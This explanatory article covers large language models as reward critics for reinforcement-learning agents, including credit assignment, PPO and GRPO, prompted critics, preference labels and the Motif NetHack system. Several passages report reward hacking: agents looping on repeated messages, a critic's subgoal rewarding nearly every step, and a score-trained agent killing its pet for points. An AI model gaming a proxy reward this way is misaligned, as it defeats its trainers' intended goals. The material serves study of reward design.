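# Large language models as reward critics for reinforcement-learning agents

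## What is an LLM reward critic, and what problem does it solve?

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour so that the reward tends to rise. An LLM reward critic is a large language model that judges the agent's behaviour during training, together with software that converts the judgement into reward. Researchers use one when the task provides too little reward to learn from, or when nobody can write a formula for good behaviour. The agent may be a small neural network that plays a game or steers a robot, or it may be a language model that browses the web or repairs software. Both kinds of agent learn by the same mathematics, but their tasks differ so much in length and content that evidence about one may not apply to the other.

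### The learning loop

As an example, a robot starts in the bottom left corner of a five-by-five grid and should reach a charging point in the top right. Its position is the state. At each step it takes one of four actions (up, down, left or right), and a move into a wall leaves it where it is. The environment then returns a new state and a reward, which is 1 on arrival at the charger and 0 at every other step. The robot chooses its actions using a policy, usually a neural network that takes in the state and outputs a probability for each action. The record of one whole attempt is called a trajectory.

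Training aims at the return, which Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, define as the discounted sum of all the rewards still to come:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.9, a robot that reaches the charger in eight moves has a return of 0.9⁷, or about 0.48, from its starting point. A robot that takes twenty moves has a return of about 0.14. The value of a state is the expected return from that state under a given policy, so it depends on the policy too. The square beside the charger has a value of nearly 1 under a policy that goes straight to the charger, and a much lower value under one that wanders.

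The environment reward in this example is sparse, meaning it comes only on success, and an agent learns slowly from it. An untrained robot moves at random. If each attempt lasts eight moves, the fewest needed to reach the charger, 70 of the 65,536 possible sequences end there, so the robot succeeds about once in 940 attempts. All other attempts earn zero, whether the robot stops one square short or never leaves the corner. On a ten-by-ten grid, which requires eighteen moves, the rate falls to about one in 1.4 million. A longer time limit improves these odds, but success still becomes rarer as the grid grows. Yang and colleagues describe the same problem in language models that reason step by step, where the probability of sampling a correct solution shrinks exponentially as the number of steps grows.

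A dense reward is nonzero at most steps. If the robot gains 0.1 for each move towards the charger and loses 0.1 for each move away, it can learn from its very first attempt. On a grid, this reward takes one line of code, but for other tasks a dense reward can be very hard to write. In *Reward Design with Language Models*, Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023) give the example of an agent that should negotiate in a "versatile" style. A person can easily give an example of versatile bargaining, but it is far from clear what function of offers and replies would measure it. The researchers therefore put the example into a prompt and used the language model's verdict on each negotiation as the reward.

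Both that verdict and the robot's 0.1 per step are proxy rewards, or stand-ins for what the designers want. Yang and colleagues point out that each term a designer adds to a reward gives the policy something else to exploit, so a sparse reward, which has fewer such terms, is harder to exploit.

### Credit over time and credit among agents

Even when the agent succeeds, it still has to work out which of its actions earned the reward. Tracing a result back to the earlier actions that led to it is called temporal credit assignment. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with a tiny decision problem in which the first action alone determines the outcome. An agent that sees only the final reward can learn this only by comparing many trajectories.

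Real tasks are much longer. Zhang's (2026) survey, *From Reasoning to Agentic*, cites a set-up on SWE-bench, a benchmark of software bugs to repair, in which a single language-model agent averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per task. The agent receives one verdict at the end, solved or not solved. If it fails after making one wrong tool call at turn 3 and dozens of sensible ones afterwards, a method that spreads the verdict evenly penalises every call equally. The survey counts 56 methods, published between January 2024 and July 2026, whose main purpose is to distribute credit more finely. Only four of them deal with several agents at once.

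When several agents share a reward, the learning problem also includes working out which agent contributed what, which is called structural credit assignment. Nagpal, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Effective and Explainable Multi-Agent Credit Assignment*, mention two robots that must lift a heavy object together. Suppose the first robot goes straight to the object and waits, while the second wanders and reaches it by luck. They lift the object, and the environment gives a team reward of 1. If each robot receives that 1 as its individual reward, training reinforces the wandering as strongly as the waiting. In the next attempt, the first robot does exactly the same, but the second never arrives. Both receive 0, so training does not reinforce the first robot's behaviour, though it was just as good as before. Nagpal and colleagues add that the team reward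 may swing even when an agent's own policy has not changed, because its partner's has.

Teams of language models have the same problem. In *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026), a "Thinker" proposes the reasoning and a "Solver" writes the final answer. Under one shared reward, both get the same signal even when one of them damaged the result. In such teams, credit or blame may also belong to things that a pair of robots lacks. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) lists roles, messages, and a coordinating model's decision to create another agent.

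Researchers use the word "structural" differently. Pignatelli and colleagues apply it to credit for individual parameters inside a neural network, and they leave multi-agent credit out of their survey. Nagpal and colleagues apply it to credit for agents, which is the sense relevant to reward critics.

### Three things that go by the name of critic or reward model

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a critic is a value network, which predicts the return from each state. Actor-critic methods train it alongside the actor, which is the policy. Suppose the robot moves from a square with a predicted value of 0.5 to one with a predicted value of 0.7. With a discount factor of 0.9 and no immediate reward, the step looks better than expected by 0.9 × 0.7 − 0.5, or 0.13. This difference is an estimate of the action's advantage, and training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely. The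 value network learns from the rewards the agent receives but does not determine what earns reward.

A reward model is a network trained on preference labels, which are judgements by people or by an AI system that one of two outputs is better than the other. It learns to give the preferred output the higher score, and that score then serves as the reward.

An LLM reward critic also determines the reward, but it needs no training on labels for the task. A general-purpose language model reads a description of the task and of the behaviour, and its verdict becomes the reward. A critic that grades a finished answer or trajectory, often against a reference answer or a list of criteria, is usually called an LLM judge. The line between a reward critic and a reward model can blur, because a language model may supply the preference labels used to train a smaller reward model, which then passes the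 language model's judgement to the agent indirectly.

The distinction matters because an error in an LLM reward critic is an error in the training goal itself, while an error in a value network is not. *Bringing Value Models Back* (Shan, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) argues that value estimates act as a baseline, and that subtracting a baseline does not change the training objective in expectation. A poor value network therefore makes learning noisier without changing the goal. Strictly, this holds only for a pure baseline. Many actor-critic methods also use predicted values in place of rewards that have not yet arrived, so a bad prediction can bias the updates. Even then, the value network is trained to predict the right rewards.

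A language model can also estimate values in place of a value network, which adds to the confusion. Shan and colleagues trained one to read a partial solution to a mathematics problem, reason about it in writing, and estimate on a scale from 0 to 10 how likely the model in training was to finish it correctly. They found that even GPT-5 did this badly when it knew too little about the model it was assessing. This is to be expected, since a value depends on the policy, unlike the correctness of a finished answer.

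Other critics produce no number. In *LangMARL* (2026), a central "language critic" reads the whole trajectory and describes each agent's contribution in words. Another component uses these descriptions to revise the agents' policies, which are also text. *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes critics whose comments guide a second attempt from those whose judgements directly set the credit for a step. Its method, PROVER, uses a judge only to select a stretch of the trajectory to examine. New runs of the environment then determine how much extra credit that stretch receives.

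### How the training itself works

The most common arrangement for teams of agents is centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, usually in a simulator, a central component can use information that no single agent will have later, such as the other agents' policies and a joint value estimate (*An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). After training, each agent acts only on its own observations. The central component is traditionally a value network for the whole team. Nagpal and colleagues use a language model instead, which reads the joint observations, the joint actions and the team reward and returns a number for each agent. The trained agents run without the language model, so even a large, slow one adds no computation when they are used.

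Proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, is an actor-critic method that limits how far one batch of experience can move the policy. Let ρ be the probability of an action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, and A the estimated advantage. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, maximise the average of

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A )

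where the clip function holds ρ inside the stated range and ε is a small number such as 0.2. If a good action had a probability of 0.25, the objective stops rising once that probability passes 0.30, so there is nothing to gain by pushing it further on the same data. On seven simulated robotics tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best run gets 1, the clipped version averaged 0.82. Without clipping or any other penalty the average was −0.39, worse than random.

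Group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, is a relative of PPO that researchers use mostly to train language models. It drops the value network, which for a language model would be another very large network to hold in memory, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. In its place the method samples a group of responses to the same prompt and compares them with one another. If response i earns reward rᵢ, its advantage, in the form given by *Part I* (2025), is

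Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If four answers earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the correct answer gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Every token in an answer shares that answer's advantage, so basic GRPO does no temporal credit assignment within a response.

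If an LLM judge scores every answer too high by the same amount, the subtraction removes the excess and does no harm to training. If it gives all four answers the same score, it provides no signal. Because the division rescales the differences, scores of 0.81, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.80 produce the same advantages as 1, 0, 0 and 0. Noise of 0.01 in the judge's scores can therefore affect the update as strongly as the difference between a right and a wrong answer.

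### Four jobs for the language model

A language model can enter this machinery in four places.

- It can score. The model reads a state or a trajectory and returns a number, or a yes or no, which becomes the reward. Kwon and colleagues used it this way.
- It can compare. The model reads two situations and returns a preference label, and a second network usually learns a reward from many such labels.
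- It can write the reward function as a program, working from a description of the task and the environment's code. Text2Reward and Eureka are early systems of this type; Eureka, as *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026) recounts, tests each program by training an agent on it and then revises the program.
- It can divide a team's reward among the agents, as in the work of Nagpal and colleagues.

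A language model can do more than one of these jobs at once. In *QLLM* (2025), it writes the code for the function that assigns credit to each agent. The jobs also differ in how often the model has to run. Once written, a reward program computes rewards for millions of steps without another query, while a model that scores behavior may have to read every trajectory. Kwon and colleagues had limited access to GPT-3, so in their simpler games they collected its judgments in batches beforehand and reused them during training.

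### What to ask of the signal

Whichever job the model does, the accuracy of its signal is easy to test in a grid world, where the true answer is known. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) asked several language models which of two trajectories was better in Darkroom, a task where an agent moves over a grid and earns reward at a goal square. The prompt contained the list of visited squares and the goal. Four open models of the Qwen2.5 family, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, did poorly, mainly because they miscounted how often the goal appeared in the list, not because they misunderstood the task. GPT-4.1 labelled all 100 test pairs correctly from the same prompt, and in a sample answer it used a snippet of Python to help with the counting.

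The reward signal should be stable, meaning that the same behaviour earns the same reward when someone asks again, rewords the prompt or reorders the options. Yang and colleagues name two known biases of LLM judges, one towards answers in a certain position and one related to length. Kwon and colleagues shuffled which outcome went with which pair of actions in their matrix games, in case the order affected GPT-3's choice. A stable signal can still be inaccurate, for example if the model miscounts in the same way every time.

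A critic that passes an accuracy test may still become unreliable during training. The test uses a fixed sample of behaviour, often from before training, while training pushes the agent toward whatever earns a high reward, including behaviour that the critic wrongly rates highly and that the sample never contained. Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward without achieving what it was meant to measure. To detect it, researchers need a gold check, a trusted measure of success that they keep out of the training reward. For the robot on the grid, the gold check is whether it reached the charger. A gold check is harder to obtain for credit given to a single step. Zhang treats a judge's opinion of a step as only a proxy until someone has calibrated it against real continuations, for instance by restoring the situation just before the step, substituting a different action, and playing the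 task out to the end. In a 64-turn software repair, that means restoring the files and running programs as well as the conversation text.

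## How does a prompted model turn behaviour into a reward?

The simplest LLM reward critic is a prompt that ends with a question. Kwon and colleagues described the procedure in 2023. Later designs mostly change how much behaviour the model reads at once and how its answer becomes a number.

### The prompt and its two parsers

The prompt has four parts: a description of the task, the user's objective, an account of the episode (one attempt at the task), and a question asking whether the behaviour met the objective. The user writes the objective once, before training. A phrase is enough for a well-known idea such as "Pareto-optimal", while something harder to define needs a few labelled examples. Two small programs, or parsers, connect the prompt to the training loop. Parser f turns the episode's states and actions into text, and parser g turns the model's answer into 1 or 0. For an episode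 τ, the reward is

r(τ) = g( LLM( task + objective + f(τ) + question ) )

Any reinforcement-learning algorithm can use this number in place of the environment reward. The researchers wrote both parsers by hand for each task.

One of their tasks was the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. The agent plays the second role for a user who wants to reject any offer below 30% of the total. The prompt gives the rules for a sum of $10, then one example in which the first player offers 22 cents and the second refuses. It marks this outcome as desirable and explains that 22 cents is less than $3.

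Now suppose the agent receives an offer of 79 cents and refuses it. The environment represents this as a number and a choice between two actions. Parser f converts it to text that states both players' shares and the refusal, and the prompt includes this text with a question about whether the outcome is desirable. The right answer is yes, which g converts to a reward of 1. If the agent had accepted the offer, the right answer would have been no, and the reward 0. If the model replies with neither word, the software skips the episode.

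### The 2023 experiments

Kwon and colleagues used text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that is now several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest. They tested it on two tasks besides the Ultimatum Game. In four classic matrix games, including the prisoner's dilemma, the model had to identify the outcomes that met an objective such as maximizing total welfare. In DealOrNoDeal, the agent bargains with a partner over books, hats and balls for up to 100 steps, and the user wants it to bargain in a particular style.

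For each objective, the researchers also wrote a true reward function, which they used only for checking. Labelling accuracy is the share of the language model's rewards that agree with the true reward during training. Agent accuracy measures how well the trained agent then behaves by the same standard. The averages over all objectives were:

| Task | Labelling accuracy | Agent accuracy | Agent accuracy after training on the true reward |
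|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum Game | 0.91 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Matrix games | 0.61 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| DealOrNoDeal | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.84 |

The accuracy of the model's labels can differ a good deal from the accuracy of the agent trained on them. In the matrix games, several outcomes may satisfy an objective, and the model scored zero if it named any wrong one. The agent needs to find only one right outcome, so it can do well on mediocre labels. The opposite happened with a small supervised model trained for comparison on the same three example negotiations. For the "versatile" style, it answered no about 96% of the time. It was still roughly as accurate as GPT-3, because about 70% of the negotiations were not versatile. But an agent that almost never receives a reward has little to learn from, and the agent trained on its labels did much worse than the one trained on GPT-3's.

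In the Ultimatum Game, the language model needed only one example if it came with an explanation. Without the explanation, labelling accuracy fell by about 32% on average and agent accuracy by about 29%. The researchers take this as evidence that language models learn efficiently from explanations. The drop may have a simpler cause, because the explanation in the printed prompt contains the user's threshold of $3. Without it, a refused offer of 22 cents could equally come from a user who wants 5% or one who wants 60%. The supervised model received the example without the explanation, so it never had the threshold. With ten examples each, the language model and the supervised model did about equally well.

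Explanations also affected GPT-3's labelling accuracy in the negotiations. For the "stubborn" style, accuracy was 0.97 with the original prompt and 0.91 when the researchers replaced "stubborn" with synonyms such as "obstinate". It averaged 0.79 when they changed or removed the explanations.

GPT-3 made its judgements for the two simpler games in advance. Its saved answers for the Ultimatum Game covered 50 proposed splits, which included every offer the agent met. The experiment therefore could not show what happens when training leads an agent into behaviour that its critic has not already judged.

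A pilot study with ten people tested objectives for which nobody had written a true reward. Each person chose a bargaining style, labelled three example negotiations and explained the labels. The researchers trained one agent on these examples and another on the same examples with the labels reversed. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the first agent's fit to their style at 3.72 on average and the second's at 1.56. The critic's rewards clearly reflected some of what participants meant, although an agent trained to do the opposite is a weak comparison.

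### Scoring each step

One verdict per episode can still work well when the judgement depends on the whole episode. *RANGER* (Mikhaylov, Konoplev et al., 2026) trained a small network to gather evidence for an answer by walking through a knowledge graph, a database that links people, places and things by their relations. The usual hand-written reward for this task is 1 if the walk ends at the right entity. It would reward a walk from Ramanujan to the Hardy–Ramanujan formula and on to Hardy, even though those links do not establish that Hardy was Ramanujan's academic advisor. In RANGER, a language model reads the finished path once and judges whether its facts imply the statement. Full support earns 1, relevant but insufficient evidence earns 0.5, and anything else earns 0. The resulting question-answering system beat one trained on the hand-written reward on most measures, though one of those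 measures was an LLM judge's score.

A single verdict on a long task leaves the agent to work out which of its actions mattered. The alternative is to show the language model one transition at a time, meaning the state before and after an action, and to reward each action separately. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2024) proposed such a method, called CALM, in *Assessing the Zero-Shot Capabilities of LLMs for Action Evaluation in RL*. The model breaks the task into subgoals and decides whether each transition achieves one. If it does, the agent earns a reward on top of the environment's.

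The researchers tested the models' judgements but did not train an agent on them. They compared several models' answers with a person's on 256 transitions from KeyRoom, a small game drawn in keyboard characters. The agent must pick up a key and unlock a door to reach the goal. In 171 of the transitions it picked up the key or unlocked the door, and in the other 85 it did neither.

When the prompt named the two subgoals, Llama 3 70B recognised only 85 of the 171 achievements, but it reported a false one in just 3 of the 85 cases with no achievement. When it had to propose subgoals itself, it recognised 165 achievements and reported 66 false ones. The paper describes the second result as close to human performance. That is generous, since Llama 3 70B was right in 72% of cases and a critic that always answered yes would have been right in 67%. Some of the errors reflect a different choice of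 subgoals, as the researchers point out, but that choice also affects what the agent is rewarded for. In one sample answer, the model listed avoiding obstacles as a subgoal and marked it achieved because the agent had moved north without hitting a wall, which would let an agent collect the reward at almost every step.

The make-up of the sample also makes the critic look better than it would in ordinary play, where very few steps achieve anything. If one step in a hundred did, then at the error rates Llama 3 70B showed with the named subgoals, about one reward in eight would go to a step that achieved something. With the model's own subgoals, about one in eighty would.

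Scoring every step also requires far more queries. In *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback*, Zheng, Henaff and colleagues (2024) trained agents for two billion steps in NetHack, the large dungeon game from which KeyRoom derives. A language model with 8 billion parameters ran on a separate processor and labelled the game's text captions as helpful or unhelpful without pausing training. In the 19 to 20 hours of training, it labelled about 810,000 captions, or 0.04% of the steps. In the simplest version, the software stores each label, reuses it whenever the same caption appears, and gives no extra reward for unlabelled captions. Another version trains a small classifier on the labels so that it can also cover similar captions.

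### Scoring with hindsight

A critic that sees a single transition has to guess what the action will lead to, while a critic that reads the finished episode can see what followed. *Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a system for language-model agents in text adventure games, prompts its critic to score every action based on its "full consequence chain, not just immediate result". The system saves these scores for later games and does not retrain the model.

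RICOL does use hindsight for training. Chen (2025), in *Towards Efficient Multi-Agent and Temporal Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning*, introduced it, and *Retrospective In-Context Learning for Temporal Credit Assignment with Large Language Models* (2026) gives the details. The agent here is itself a language model, although its tasks are small grid worlds. After each attempt, a second language model, the reflector, takes one state at a time, reads what happened from there on, and writes advice for that state. It might advise picking up the green key before heading for the grey box. The software adds the advice to the agent's prompt and compares the probability of each action with and without it. The estimated advantage of action a in state s is

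A(s, a) = β log( π′(a|s) / π(a|s) ) + a constant for that state

where π is the policy without the advice, π′ is the policy with it, and β sets the scale. Suppose the advice raises the probability of picking up the key from 0.2 to 0.6 and lowers that of moving forward from 0.5 to 0.25. With β at 1, the logarithms are 1.10 and −0.69, so training makes picking up the key more likely and moving forward less likely. Neither model has to write down a score.

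A theorem in the paper states that, for any two policies, this log ratio matches the advantage under some reward function. This includes policies that follow bad advice, for which the matching reward function belongs to another task. Only experiments can show whether the advantages fit the intended task. The researchers ran one in a corridor with a key at the left end and a door at the right, where they could calculate the true advantages. With about 10 attempts, the method estimated them as accurately as the standard Monte Carlo method, which averages the returns of many attempts, did with about 1,000.

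The advice works best on the attempt that prompted it. In a test on 1,000 trajectories, the agent's choices, measured against an expert's, were 7.2% more accurate when the advice was applied to the same states than when it was applied to a different trajectory.

The larger test used four tasks from BabyAI, a grid world with written instructions. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters was the agent, and GPT-4o mini wrote the advice. RICOL reached success rates comparable to PPO's with about a fiftieth of the environment steps that PPO needed to train a small network from scratch, and about a tenth of those it needed to train another 3-billion-parameter language model. The trained agent also outperformed GPT-4o mini, which succeeded at most 40% of the time when it played the tasks itself. The comparison leaves out the reflector's computation, which includes generating advice for every state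 visited. Training also switched to the real environment reward in a second stage, so the final success rates do not come from the advice alone.

A separate test replaced the reflector with simple right-or-wrong feedback and reversed some of it at random. The agent still learned when only 70% of the feedback was correct. Random mistakes tend to cancel out over many attempts, but a language model may misjudge the same situation the same way every time.

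### A language model scores a driver

Anvar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs The Way Forward?*, compared three kinds of driver in a highway simulator. The first was a small network that learned from the environment reward, which favours speed and penalises collisions. The second was a language model that chose every action. The third was a small network that learned from the environment reward plus a language model's score for each step. To score a step, the language model receives a prompt with the car's speed and its time to collision with the vehicle ahead, before and after the action, and returns a number from 0 to 10.

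The researchers used two open models, Qwen3-14B and Gemma3-12B. They combined the score with the environment reward in three ways, which they call dense, averaged and centred. The table gives their results for 100 drives on the main highway. The small networks had trained for 50,000 steps. A speed score of 0 corresponds to 20 metres per second and a score of 1 to 30.

| Driver | Drives without a collision | Speed score | Lane changes per drive |
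|---|---|---|---|
| Environment reward only | 89% | 0.68 | 4.47 |
| Qwen drives | 87% | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| Gemma drives | 91% | 0.07 | 0 |
| Qwen scores, dense | 91% | 0.32 | 2.07 |
| Qwen scores, averaged | 57% | 0.78 | 7.83 |
| Qwen scores, centred | 80% | 0.70 | 8.22 |
| Gemma scores, dense | 95% | 0.23 | 2.45 |
| Gemma scores, averaged | 99% | 0.26 | 1.15 |
| Gemma scores, centred | 97% | 0.22 | 0.68 |

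With Gemma as critic, the network crashed less and drove much more slowly. Its average speed fell from about 27 metres per second to about 22, even though the prompt sets a target of roughly 30 when that is safe. The same pattern held in all the study's road layouts and with shorter training. Part of the safety gain may be an artefact of the simulator, because the other cars pull ahead of a slow driver and leave an empty road behind them.

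Qwen's scores had no such consistent effect. Across all road layouts and training lengths, the share of drives without a collision ranged from 46% to 96%. The formulas for combining the two signals do not support Anvar and colleagues' claim that the choice of formula explains much of this variation. Let R be the environment reward and s the language model's score, both between 0 and 1. The dense reward is R + s, and the averaged reward is half of that. The centred reward starts as R + s − 0.5, which ranges from −0.5 to 1.5, and the researchers then rescale it to between 0 and 1. The natural way to do this is to add 0.5 and divide by 2, which gives (R + s)/2, the same as the averaged reward.

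The dense reward is twice as large, which can affect training but not which policy is best. Yet with Qwen as critic, the averaged version avoided collisions in 57% of highway drives and the centred version in 80%. If the two rewards are the same, this 23-point gap must come from chance differences between training runs. The gap is also larger than any safety gain in the table. The slower driving under Gemma is more believable because it appeared in every run.

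### What the text leaves out

The driving agent receives the time to collision for its own lane and for the lanes to its left and right, but the scoring prompt omits the side lanes. Staying behind a slow lorry is a poor choice if the left lane is clear and a sensible one if it is not, but the prompt is identical in both cases, so the critic cannot distinguish them. In the pipeline's notation, if f(τ₁) = f(τ₂), a critic that answers consistently must give r(τ₁) = r(τ₂).

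The missing lanes do not explain all of the caution. When the language models drove by themselves, their prompt included all three lanes, but they still almost never changed lanes. In one test case, a collision was one second away in the current lane and four seconds away in the right lane. Both models chose to slow down and stay where they were.

Some descriptions of an agent's behaviour leave out nothing that matters. The negotiators in DealOrNoDeal had only five kinds of move, such as proposing a split or agreeing to one, so the transcript contained everything they did. Some participants in Kwon and colleagues' pilot study asked for a polite or considerate negotiator. The critic could judge politeness only by the offers, which were also the agent's only way to be polite.

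Even a complete description is of little use if the model misreads it. In *Guiding Exploration in Reinforcement Learning Through LLM-Augmented Observations* (2025), a language model suggested actions to an agent in a grid world drawn in keyboard characters. The model read the grid correctly for 76% of its suggestions, and its reasoning was sound in 84% of those, so it got both right about 64% of the time. It gave hints rather than rewards, but a critic would have to read the same kind of grid.

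Small changes in format can matter as much as changes in content. Llama 3 70B recognised 85 of the 171 achievements when Pignatelli and colleagues put a space between the characters of the KeyRoom screen, and 15 without the spaces. Gemma 2B recognised none on the full screen, but when the researchers cropped the screen to the nine-by-nine area around the agent, it recognised 131, with 42 false reports. Cropping presumably helped by removing distracting information. Adding the action's name to the prompt raised Mixtral's share of correct answers on the full screen from 67% to 79%, but lowered Llama 3 70B's from 65% to 53%. A description that suits one model may therefore fail with another, so designers need to test it on the model that will do the scoring.

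Parser g discards more information when it reduces the answer to 1 or 0. Zheng and colleagues point out that, if the only labels are helpful and unhelpful, finding a few gold pieces in NetHack earns the same reward as finding hundreds. The half mark in RANGER and the ten-point scale in the driving study preserve more of the difference. But a scale only helps if the model uses it consistently, so that a 7 means the same at the end of training as at the start. A model that only picks the better of two situations does not need a scale.

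## Why ask the model to compare situations instead of scoring them?

Asking a language model which of two situations is better avoids the problem of an inconsistent scale. But each preference label carries little information, so training needs many of them. It also needs a way to turn the labels into numbers, because the agent still learns from a numerical reward. Researchers had already developed such a method for human judges, and later systems mostly replaced the person with a language model.

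### From votes to a score

The method trains a small neural network that gives every state s a score σ(s). The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952, converts the scores of two states into the probability P that the judge prefers state a to state b:

P = exp(σ(a)) / ( exp(σ(a)) + exp(σ(b)) ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), where d = σ(a) − σ(b)

Only the gap d matters. A gap of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a gap of 2 gives 0.88. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the labels. It does this by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which is large when the network gave a low probability to the judge's actual choice. If the judge prefers a in a share p of its answers, the loss for this pair is

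L(d) = −p ln P − (1 − p) ln(1 − P)

The slope of L with respect to d is P − p, so the loss is lowest where P equals p. Solving for the gap gives

d = ln( p / (1 − p) )

Suppose a researcher asks the model about the same pair four times. A 3–1 vote gives a score gap of ln 3, or about 1.10. A 2–2 vote gives a gap of ln 1, or 0, so the two states get the same score. A 4–0 vote has no finite solution, because the loss keeps falling as the gap grows. In practice the gap stays finite, because training stops and the network also has to fit other pairs.

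The gap therefore measures how consistently the judge prefers one state, not how much better that state is. If the judge always prefers ten gold pieces to none and a thousand to ten, training on its labels pushes both gaps up without limit. Consistency still roughly indicates the size of the difference, because the judge is more likely to give inconsistent answers when two states are nearly equal.

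Many systems ask about each pair only once. The network then pools the answers for similar pairs, which can remove some of the judge's errors. Lin, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Noisy Feedback*, tested this in a grid world where the agent needs a key to open a locked door. Llama 3 70B ordered 89% of the test pairs correctly, and the network trained on its labels ordered 97% correctly.

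### Comparisons against scores on the same images

*RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct test of comparing against scoring, using models that can read images. While an agent practises in a simulator, the software stores pictures of the scene. At intervals it draws random pairs of pictures and asks the model which one better achieves a goal such as "to open the drawer". The model first describes and compares the pictures in writing, and a second prompt turns that text into a label. If the model reports no difference, the software discards the pair. A network learns a reward function from the labels, and the software uses it to recalculate the rewards for all stored experience.

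The researchers also had the same model score single images from 0 to 1, with the same number of queries, and trained a network to predict those scores. They ran both versions on seven simulated tasks, from balancing a pole to folding a cloth, and comparisons produced better agents on all seven. In the drawer task, the reward learned from scores stayed at zero throughout a successful run, probably because the model had scored most of the training images 0. With comparisons, the model can still favour one of two nearly closed drawers even if it would score both 0.

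The preference labels were more often right than wrong on every task, and accuracy generally rose with the difference in progress between the two images. On six of the seven tasks, agents trained on these labels matched or outperformed agents trained on error-free labels from the benchmark's own reward function. However, Wang and colleagues made the comparisons easier in the three robot-arm tasks by making the arm transparent in the images, moving the camera so that the target object was near the centre, and starting the gripper close to the object.

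A single image cannot show how fast something is moving or what happened earlier. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) therefore gives the model the first, middle and last frames of each stretch of behaviour. It also omits the reward network and trains the policy directly on the preference labels.

Comparing does not always work better than scoring. In NetHack, Zheng and colleagues tested a version of their system, ONI, that ranked pairs of captions, and found no significant gain over a classifier trained on helpful-or-unhelpful labels. They suggest that their agents saw too few distinct messages, all from the early game, for a finer reward to matter. Comparison may also help more when progress is gradual, as with opening a drawer, than when a message marks an event that either happened or did not, such as finding a hidden passage. Both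 experiments used models that are now several generations old, and current models may be better at both scoring and comparing.

### Motif

The best-known system of this type plays NetHack. The game prints a short message on 10 to 20% of its screens, such as "The door opens." In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) used these messages as captions. They first trained agents on the game score for a billion steps and saved episodes along the way, which gave them a mixture of weak and stronger play. They then drew 500,000 pairs from about ten million saved observations.

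The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 compared the two messages in each pair. It received no picture of the dungeon and no list of possible actions. The prompt included an instruction to draw on knowledge of NetHack and listed killing monsters, collecting gold and going downstairs as examples of good play. The model analysed both messages, then chose one or neither, with "neither" counting as half a vote for each. A small network that reads messages character by character learned to score them from these choices, so the agent could train without the language model.

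The researchers corrected the scores in two ways before using them as reward. For a message m that has appeared N times so far in the episode, counting the present one, the reward is

r(m) = σ(m) / N³ if σ(m) is at or above the median score, and 0 otherwise

The threshold removes much of the noise from mistaken labels, but it also removes all penalties. Messages about kicking the pet kitten scored near the bottom, yet they get a reward of 0, the same as a harmless message just below the median.

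The count correction stops the agent from collecting the same reward repeatedly. The second appearance of a message earns an eighth of the first reward and the third earns a twenty-seventh, so repeating a message forever earns only about 1.2 times the first reward in total. Without this correction, the agent fell into endless loops. The language model favoured messages about armour and weapons, but the agent had no actions for using either.

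An agent trained only on Motif's reward reached a higher game score than an agent trained on the score itself, and an agent trained on both scored higher still. The score-trained agent hurried deeper into the dungeon, where monsters are more dangerous. The agent trained only on Motif's reward killed more monsters and lived longer. It killed its pet in 33% of games, compared with 99% for the score-trained agent, which gained points by doing so.

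The other tasks gave an environment reward only on success. Two of them required the agent to reach the third or fourth level of the dungeon. Agents trained on the environment reward alone never succeeded, while Motif made significant progress. On the easiest task, reaching the second level, a standard bonus for novelty gave better final results than Motif. The hardest task was to find the Oracle, a character who lives more than five levels down. Motif succeeded about 30% of the time with both rewards combined.

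Klissarov and colleagues attribute much of the gain to rewarding actions that may lead to progress later. Opening a door achieves nothing by itself, but the agent is rewarded at once, so it does not have to trace a later discovery back to the door. The model's preferences can rest on poor reasoning, however. In one printed answer, Llama 2 preferred a message about an upward staircase over one about solid stone because the staircase suggested a way deeper into the dungeon, although it leads back toward the surface.

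The game score also influenced Motif's reward, even for the agent that never received the score during training. The dataset came from agents trained on the score, and the prompt told the model to prefer agents that maximise it. Without that instruction, the agent still performed well, though less well than before.

### Prompt wording and misalignment by composition

Changing the instruction in the prompt changed the agent's behaviour in the intended direction. Compared with a prompt that gave no hints, an instruction to prefer gold increased the gold collected by 106%, and an instruction to prefer combat increased kills by 150%. An instruction to go down the dungeon increased descents by only 17%.

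Rewording the prompt also had a large effect on one task, even though the meaning stayed nearly the same. The new prompt called the texts "messages" instead of "descriptions", asked for comments on uncertainty, and asked which message showed improvement towards the goal. On the game-score task, agents trained with the two prompts performed about equally well. On the Oracle task, the agent trained with the new wording went down the dungeon to look for the Oracle, while the agent trained with the original wording almost never left the first level.

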